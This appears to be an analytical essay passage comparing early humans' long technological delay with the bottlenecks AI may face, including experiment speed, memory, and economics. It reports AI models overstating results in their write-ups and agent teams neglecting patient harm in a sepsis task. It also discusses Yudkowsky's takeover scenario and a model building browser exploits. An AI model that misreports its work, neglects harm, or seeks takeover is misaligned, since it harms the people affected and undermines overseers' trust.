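The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better test, since they already knew how to live in the Arctic. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members. According to Boyd and colleagues, the survivors remembered kayaks, fish spears and bows but no longer knew how to make them. They went without for about 40 years, until around 1862, when visitors from Baffin Island taught them to make the tools again. Their population shrank in the meantime and then recovered some of its numbers. Nobody recorded how hard they had tried to rebuild the lost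 tools, though they had strong reason to try.

### How long wheat took to change

The ears of wild wheat break apart when ripe and scatter their seeds. Domesticated wheat has mutations that keep its ears whole until someone threshes them, though these mutations would be harmful in the wild. When people cut ripe ears and sow some of the grain, they gather more seed from the plants with whole ears, so these plants slowly become more common.

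In *How fast was wild wheat domesticated?* (2006), Ken-ichi Tanno and George Willcox examined ancient wheat remains from western Asia. Wheat whose ears don't shatter appeared about 9,500 years ago, roughly a thousand years after Tanno and Willcox think cultivation began. Shattering wheat was still common in fields 7,500 years ago, so the change took more than 2,000 years.

Wheat produces one generation a year, but that doesn't explain why it took so long. Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies had estimated in 1990, using harvesting experiments, that the change could take as little as 20 to 200 years. A simple calculation gives similar figures. Wheat mostly pollinates itself, so if plants with whole ears contribute a fraction s more seed to the next crop, the ratio of whole-eared to shattering plants grows by that fraction every year. Going from one plant in a million to half the field then takes:

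years = ln(1,000,000) / ln(1 + s)

| Advantage of whole ears (s) | Years to reach half the field |
|---|---|
| 60% | 29 |
| 10% | 145 |
| 0.5% | 2,770 |

The archaeological finds look more like the last row. Early farmers may have cut the ears before they were ripe, picked up fallen grain, or gone back to wild stands for seed after a bad year. Each of these would have weakened the advantage.

Someone who understood heredity could have done this much faster. After the other ears had fallen, a plant that kept its seeds would have been fairly easy to spot. Sowing only that plant's seeds would have produced 810,000 plants after four harvests, if each plant produced 30 more. Knowledge could have cut about 2,000 years to perhaps five, but each step would still have had to wait for a harvest. Today's plant breeders also have to wait for the plants, though they can grow up to six generations of wheat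 a year under artificial light.

### Can people improve a machine they don't understand?

In 2019 Maxime Derex, who had earlier run the experiment with virtual fishing nets, and three colleagues tested whether technology can improve without anyone understanding it. They used a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Each of its four spokes carried a weight that could be set at any of 12 positions. Weights near the centre make the wheel easier to spin, while weights placed off balance can give it a faster start.

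Seventy French students took part, in 14 chains of five. Each student saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds, then had five attempts to make the wheel faster. Afterwards, the students were shown ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

On their final attempts, the first students in each chain averaged 124 metres an hour, and the fifth students averaged 146. The highest possible speed was about 154, so the chains achieved roughly 70 percent of the possible improvement. Average scores on the test of understanding barely changed, from 4.6 to 4.5 out of 10.

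In a second version, another 70 students could also write down a theory for the next person. Their wheels were no better than the first group's. Most theories mentioned only one of the two things that mattered, or neither. Students who received a theory about one of them understood that one better and the other worse, partly because they stopped trying other kinds of wheel.

The experiment's measure of understanding was questionable, which weakens the apparent evidence that testing and copying can replace thinking. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes a repeat of the experiment in Lyon, where the researchers noticed that the original test let students answer "no difference", which was always wrong. Students who expected each answer to be right about equally often could have lost marks for that reason alone. When the researchers used longer tests without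 this answer, understanding improved along with the wheels.

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version of the experiment, run with 90 people in Gothenburg. The written theories got better over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. People's scores for comparing pairs of wheels were unrelated to the quality of their theories or the speed of their wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original experiment trained people to build wheels but tested them on something else.

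The students didn't search blindly either. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Morin points out that they avoided arrangements that were bad in both respects. Each chain tried only 25 of the 20,736 possible wheels (12 positions on each of four spokes), but the best of 25 random wheels would on average be in the top 4 percent, so blind trial and error could also have done fairly well.

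People who make tools for a living show a similar mixture. Researchers interviewed skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, and found that they could make good bows while understanding only some of the trade-offs in the design.

A trained physicist could probably have calculated a nearly perfect wheel design before the first attempt. Thinking can replace testing here, but only for someone who has learned a theory that other people built from centuries of tests.

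### Could slow testing explain the delay?

Modern brains probably preceded the extinctions in Australia by about 100,000 years. The table shows how many results a group could have obtained, one after another, in that time. The figure for poisoning is a guess.

| Test | Time for a result | Results in 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping a stone in a new way | 1 day | 36 million |
| Planting a seed and harvesting it | 1 year | 100,000 |
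| Noticing slow poisoning from food | 20 years | 5,000 |
| Changing wheat without meaning to | 2,000 years | 50 |

The most complex stone tools gained about one manufacturing step every 50,000 years, but someone could try a new way of shaping a stone in an afternoon, so slow testing can't explain such slow progress. Even domesticating wheat, one of the slowest processes in the table, would take up only about 2 percent of the delay.

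The table also doesn't suggest that people lacked time to think. More probably, people tried many things but their groups failed to keep the results, as the population models suggest. The Polar Inuit lost in one epidemic what their ancestors had needed a very long time to develop. Testing was the slow step for particular advances, especially those involving crops and slow-acting poisons, but it doesn't explain the delay as a whole.

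That weakens the argument that AI would face a similar delay. If early humans had spent 100,000 years waiting for experiments, it would suggest that learning about the world is very slow for anyone, including an AI. But if the delay came from failing to keep results, that is much less of a problem for a machine that can store them.

### Kelly's criticism of "thinkism"

The argument that experiments limit the speed of progress doesn't depend on the delay, though. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argues that nobody could work out how the human body ages just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it. Cells take days, months or years to respond to an experiment. He says physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still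 learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Kelly doesn't think simulations remove the problem. A simulation of a cell runs faster than a real cell only because it leaves something out, so researchers still have to check against real cells whether the omission matters. He accepts that AI will speed up science considerably, but not that it will bring instant discoveries.

AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, overtook centuries of human experience at the board game Go within days. *Limits to Learning* attributes this to the program playing against itself, which let it produce as much data as it needed. Data about the real world can't be produced this way, so an AI that tried to do something unprecedented, such as taking over the world, would have to learn by trying and failing where people could see it.

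This is a good reason to doubt that a clever machine could get everything right the first time. But the essay doesn't show how many failures such a machine would need, and a more intelligent system might need far fewer than people do.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky gives three answers to this objection. The first is that most laboratories close at night. If instruments were the slow step, nobody would leave them idle while the researchers slept. Astronomers and particle physicists do schedule every minute on their equipment, so instruments do limit progress in those fields. He infers that thinking is the slow step in most others.

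The observation shows less than it seems to. If a laboratory runs for eight hours a day, researchers who never slept could use it only three times as much, because its instruments would then be running all day and night. A dark laboratory may also be in the middle of an experiment. The biologists may have gone home because their cells need to grow in an incubator until morning.

Yudkowsky's second answer is that people make poor use of the data they already have. He compares a superintelligence to a civilisation locked in a box with a slow internet connection, studying every scrap of information for clues. His third answer is that people invest in speeding up whichever step is slowest. Nobody has had much reason to build extremely fast robotic hands for slow human brains to direct. Once instruments are the slowest step, faster ones become much more valuable.

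He concedes that building instruments takes longer than rewriting a program, so an AI might have to wait, but he expects the wait to seem short to an outside observer. In a joking footnote, an AI takes over the world in four days and complains that, by its own sense of time, its custom-made proteins took 20,000 years to arrive. That AI would be thinking nearly two million times as fast as a person. But faster thinking would not shorten the delivery time if the proteins took four months to arrive.

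How much faster thought helps depends on how a project divides its time. Suppose researchers alternate between thinking and testing, and thinking takes up a share f of the total. If thinking becomes k times faster, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

The table uses k = 1,000. In the last column, better choices also make nine-tenths of the tests unnecessary.

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up from faster thinking | With 90% fewer tests as well |
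|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times | 92 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 20 times |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 11 times |

When testing takes most of the time, thinking faster is almost useless, but choosing better tests is still very valuable. Kelly's argument therefore works well against faster thinking but less well against greater intelligence, because a more intelligent researcher can learn more from each experiment and skip uninformative ones.

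Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence might take a while to build advanced tools if it were dropped into the thirteenth century without any knowledge of physics or chemistry. He concedes a lot about the delay here, since people 100,000 years ago had far less to work with. His case for a rapid rise depends on the instruments and data that exist now.

### What happened after AlphaFold

Yudkowsky also made a forecast that has since been tested. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and for decades biologists had mostly found those shapes through slow laboratory work. Yudkowsky wrote that if thought alone could predict them, molecular nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, was "liable to follow very soon thereafter". In his scenario, an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours,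 and uses the proteins to build tiny factories.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting the structures of single proteins in 2020. By 2022 the company had released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and biologists now use them routinely. Two of AlphaFold 2's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins. Six years after AlphaFold 2, nobody has announced a molecular factory of the kind Yudkowsky described.

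Taken literally, the forecast was wrong, but he presented it as part of a series of arguments and counterarguments, and he was imagining an AI already far more capable than any human scientist. AlphaFold predicts protein structures but can't plan a research programme. Protein folding turned out not to require a superintelligence, so solving it was weak evidence that one had arrived. No one has yet been able to test what a superintelligence could do with the same tools.

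AlphaFold is also evidence against Kelly's view. It used existing data to predict the shapes of millions of proteins that nobody had examined in a laboratory, which replaced a huge number of future experiments. This is what Yudkowsky meant by underused data. But the data AlphaFold learned from included about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over roughly half a century.

Designing a useful protein also takes more than knowing its shape. In 2023 Baker's laboratory described RFdiffusion, an AI program for designing proteins. For each of five targets, the team made fewer than 100 designs meant to stick to it, and about 19 percent of them worked. An earlier method had required testing tens of thousands of designs per target. Better design therefore removed more than 99 percent of the tests, but the team still had to run laboratory tests to find out which designs worked.

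### Mathematics has moved fastest

In 2013 Yudkowsky called mathematics the clearest example of a field limited only by how fast people think. If he was right, AI should have its greatest effect there, and so far it has. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI and human mathematicians had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any earlier year was four.

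Nobody has published a similar count for biology or physics, so the comparison is loose. Kelly never claimed that mathematics needs a laboratory, so he could also have predicted the result. That result therefore doesn't settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky about other fields.

Mathematics also involves trial and error. An AI can try an enormous number of approaches to a proof, and a computer can check each step of a formal proof almost instantly. As in Go, the AI can learn from as many attempts as its hardware allows. AI's rapid progress in mathematics might therefore show what intelligence can do without tests, or what it can do when tests take almost no time or effort. The two are hard to separate in practice, but neither requires experiments in the outside world.

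### AI research is in between

AI researchers can try most of their ideas on a computer, but testing a new training method can take a lot of computing power. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well AI models choose experiments. A model designed experiments for eight open-ended research tasks and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, so it needed about 57 percent less computation. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

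This is the most direct evidence that better thinking can replace experiments. It covers only eight tasks, and the doubling can't go on forever if every answer needs at least one real test.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports a less impressive result. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the human method.

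The models had experiments available and apparently failed for lack of a good enough idea, which suggests that thinking was the slow step. But a few thousand dollars is far less than a leading laboratory spends, so more tests might also have helped.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most to recent gains in what models can do. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. When the researchers are themselves AI models, the same computers do both the thinking and the testing, so a shortage of computing power would slow both. The importance of computing power therefore does not by itself show that testing is the bottleneck.

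In AI research, intelligence can already replace more than half of the experiments on some tasks, and will probably replace more as models improve. But researchers still need large training runs to find out whether an idea works at full scale.

### Medicine and particle physics

Medicine is likely to move more slowly. A clever designer can cut the number of candidate drugs, as RFdiffusion did for proteins, and better instruments can give early signs of whether a treatment is working. But a drug that seems to slow ageing after six months may do harm after ten years, much as boiled manioc seems safe at first. Researchers can replace the ten-year trial with a quick blood test only after showing that the test predicts what happens ten years later, which means waiting the ten years at least once for a new kind of treatment.

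Particle physics probably leaves the least room for intelligence to replace experiments. Yudkowsky admits that faster-thinking physicists would have no obvious way to speed it up, and that astronomers who thought twice as fast might only be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". Cleverer physicists might still find something in old data that everyone else had missed, so Kelly goes too far in saying that they would learn nothing without a new collider. They might also design a cheaper machine. But if two theories agree about every recorded collision and differ only at higher energies, physicists will have to build something that reaches those energies.

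## Which causes of the delay would also slow AI?

AI isn't limited by the shortage of people and knowledge that held back early humans, but slow experiments still delay it, and it has memory problems of its own. The table covers the main causes suggested for the delay, including some with little evidence.

| Suggested cause of the delay | Does AI have the same problem? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Few minds | No | A company can run thousands of copies of one model |
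| Short lives | Partly | Models don't age, but they can only work with a limited amount of text at once |
| Skills lost at death | Partly | Trained models copy exactly, but agents lose much of what they learn while working |
| Slow speech | Mostly no | Agents write much faster than people talk |
| No stock of knowledge | No | Developers train models on human writing |
| Punished novelty | Possibly something similar | Copies of one model may all try the same things |
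| Bad climate | Something similar | AI needs chips, electricity and permission |
| Slow experiments | Yes, in many fields | Crops, cells and patients take time to respond |

### Numbers and speed

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents working in parallel found the proof in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work, or 100 years for a single agent working nonstop.

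The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. Each agent wrote roughly 30 words a second, about 12 times as fast as people talk. Most of this text was probably reasoning that no other agent read. Each agent sent a message about once every 20 minutes on average.

OpenAI could also redirect the agents in ways no human group could. After about 100 agents solved a related problem in 50 hours, the company moved agents from other projects to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. It collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on in new instructions. Partway through, it switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model. In Powell and colleagues' simulations of early humans, by contrast, ideas spread between groups only when people moved.

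The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model, including about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

Credit for the method is disputed. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had made significant progress on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleges that rumours of their method reached OpenAI, which then used its model to finish the proof. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. If Buckmaster is right, the proof is weaker evidence that AI can find such methods by itself, but it still shows how quickly thousands of copies can develop an idea.

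AI agents may soon far outnumber the people alive when farming began. Elliot Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents, about 500 times that population. The figure assumes the agents use cheap models, which are less capable than the ones that solved Navier–Stokes.

### Starting with human knowledge

Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so a new model starts with roughly the knowledge that humans have accumulated so far. The lack of accumulated knowledge that Vinding blames for the delay would therefore hardly slow AI.

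But people never write down much of what they know, especially about physical work. A book on tracking animals leaves out most of what a good tracker notices. Even so, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two language models above every system designed specifically for controlling robots. On five sets of tests, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months. Robots remain slow, however, and can't yet do most of the real-world tasks that Playground tracks.

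Office work can also depend on unwritten knowledge. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. This may be partly because the models lacked knowledge that the staff had picked up on the job, but they may also have been less able than the staff.

AI also depends on people continuing to share what they discover. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the dispute over credit for the solution raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. If many decide they can't, this may delay AI's access to some new ideas.

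### Do agents keep what they learn?

Copying a trained AI loses nothing, so α, which represents copying loss in Henrich's model, is zero. Even a single copy would preserve everything the AI learned in training.

It is harder to keep what an agent learns afterwards. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes two ways to do it. Developers can train the model further on its experience, or leave the model unchanged and improve the notes and tools around it. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests simple versions of the second approach, such as keeping the whole conversation or giving the agent a notepad.

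Epoch AI tests whether such notes help by having models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure board game, eight times for practice and then twice for a score. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found little sign that models learned from repeated play, even over 30 games.

That soon changed. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares models that played ten games with models that played only two. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 5 more of the game's 21 objectives with the extra practice. Other leading models gained 2 or 3. Playing 18 games instead of 10 brought little further improvement.

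An outside audit of an earlier version of the test found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Agents need good notes because they can process only a limited amount of text at once. In most of the tests, the system condensed an agent's history whenever it reached 250,000 tokens, which happened several times in a game that takes an experienced person two to four hours. In this respect agents are very short-lived, although the model can last indefinitely.

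Storing more information can make an agent perform worse. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, describes a study in which agents had to cope with facts that changed. An agent that added to its memory but never removed anything scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31.

Agents learn better within a single task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to solve levels in unfamiliar environments. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* finds that agents' learning speed during long tasks has doubled about every three months.

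Agents in late 2026 can keep some of what they learn from one task to the next, but not reliably. This resembles the loss of skills in early human groups, though it should be much easier to fix. An early human who improved a trap had no comparable way to pass on the improvement, but developers can copy one agent's useful notes to every other agent or train the next model on its experience.

### Do more agents make better decisions?

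Many capable agents won't necessarily work well together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same Claude model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers.

In one test, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

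With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second test, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So the gap showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

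The teams checked the finished sepsis program less often than single agents did, and were less likely to notice harm or to fix the harm they noticed. These differences statistically explained 84 percent of the safety gap in the sepsis test, but they explained the gap in the news test less well. Adding a group chat or having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety document for the whole team.

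This differs from the loss of knowledge in early human groups, because each agent could probably have found the fault alone. The teams also saved more money when they missed more patients, so the results don't show that they were worse at the work in general. But Srinivasan and colleagues show that a thousand copies of a careful agent won't necessarily be careful as a group. Adding a new role and a document was enough to fix the problem, and doing that is far quicker than waiting for human institutions to develop.

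Agents may also be too alike. In Epoch AI's July tests, models were free to experiment in most of their games, but each used its favourite of the 32 deck types in at least half of its practice games. The effect was similar to the one Deutsch attributes to strict customs, although nobody was punishing the models for trying something new. In Henrich's terms, the spread of results, β, was small. OpenAI dealt with this risk in the Navier–Stokes project by encouraging groups to try different approaches.

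### Capability without much economic effect

AI needs chips, electricity, factories and people's permission to turn its ability to solve problems into power over the world. A lack of any of these could limit it, much as the ice-age climate limited farming.

Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) reports a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on data centres, power systems and specialised chips between 2025 and 2032. As a share of the US economy, that is more than was spent in past booms in railways, highways or telecommunications. The construction also needs public consent, and Collyns (2026), in *Data Centers*, describes heated opposition to it in the United States.

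So far, the economy has changed much less than AI's abilities have. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that building data centres has raised US output by only about 0.3 percent. Spending on data centres has risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of the economy, but about 1 percentage point of that goes on imported equipment. This estimate covers only the effect of the spending. Furman sees signs that AI is also making workers more productive, but calls them "debatable and not large".

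US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on overall productivity appears small. They think most of the transition is still to come.

Economic output is only one measure of power, though. Hunter-gatherers helped wipe out most of Australia's largest animals while using very little energy. AI could likewise have a large effect before it makes up much of the economy. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which a freely available model built working attacks on six versions of the web browser Firefox for about $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users.

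### Is this a new delay?

The small economic effect of such capable systems could be the start of a new delay, in which AI is very intelligent but has little power. The usual precedent is electricity. Public power stations opened in the 1880s, but the large gains in American manufacturing didn't come until the 1920s. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, explains that factories had been built around large central engines that drove machines through belts. Electricity made better factories possible, but only if owners were willing to redesign the whole building.

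Firms may have to reorganise in the same way to benefit from AI. Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), reports Furman's view that perhaps 10 percent of firms have worked out how to make large gains, most have barely started, and some have become less productive while they experiment. Furman expects labour productivity to grow by about 2.5 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent, whereas some people in Silicon Valley hope for 10 percent. Output per hour would double in 28 years at 2.5 percent growth and in seven years at 10 percent.

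There are also good reasons to expect a shorter delay for AI than for electricity. Firms can use AI through computers they already own, and AI can help them reorganise. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Bogaart and her colleagues find that the computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. Furman himself thinks firms are using only a small part of what current models can do, so productivity could keep rising even if the models stopped improving.

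The Federal Reserve study appeared less than four years after ChatGPT's release, too soon to tell which side is right. But even a 40-year delay, like the one for electricity, would be about 2,000 times shorter than the 85,000 years or more between the appearance of modern brains and the extinctions in Australia.

### What the growth model predicts

In Kremer's model, the wait is shorter with more minds at the start or more discoveries per mind, and AI could have both. The table starts from the earlier example of 1 million people who wait 300,000 years. The last column uses Roodman's lower estimate of how strongly growth depends on size.

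| Minds at the start | Discoveries per mind, compared with the example | Wait in Kremer's model | Wait with Roodman's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | the same | 300,000 years | 300,000 years |
| 1 million | 100 times as many | 3,000 years | 3,000 years |
| 2 billion | the same | 150 years | 4,600 years |
| 2 billion | 100 times as many | 1.5 years | 46 years |

The 2 billion is Stewart's upper estimate of the number of agents, and the 100 is only an illustration. These figures are not forecasts, but they show that the model that produces a very long delay for early humans can also produce a very short one for AI. The two estimates in the last row differ by a factor of 30, which shows how much the answer depends on details that nobody has measured well.

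The short waits depend on several assumptions:

- More discoveries must lead to more AI. For people, this link broke when richer families chose to have fewer children. AI companies can spend extra income on more chips, but only as fast as factories can make them and power stations can run them.
- The agents must make different discoveries. If 10,000 copies all have the same idea, they count as one mind.
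- Agents must keep what they discover and pass it on, which they still do unreliably.
- Testing must not hold everything up. This is a reasonable assumption in mathematics, but not in medicine.

The first assumption requires less than it seems to, because better software can increase the number of agents without new chips. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that improved algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the same computers could run nine times as many agents of equal ability after two years. If AI does more and more of this research, the number of agents could grow very quickly while the supply of electricity, factories and robots grew much more slowly.
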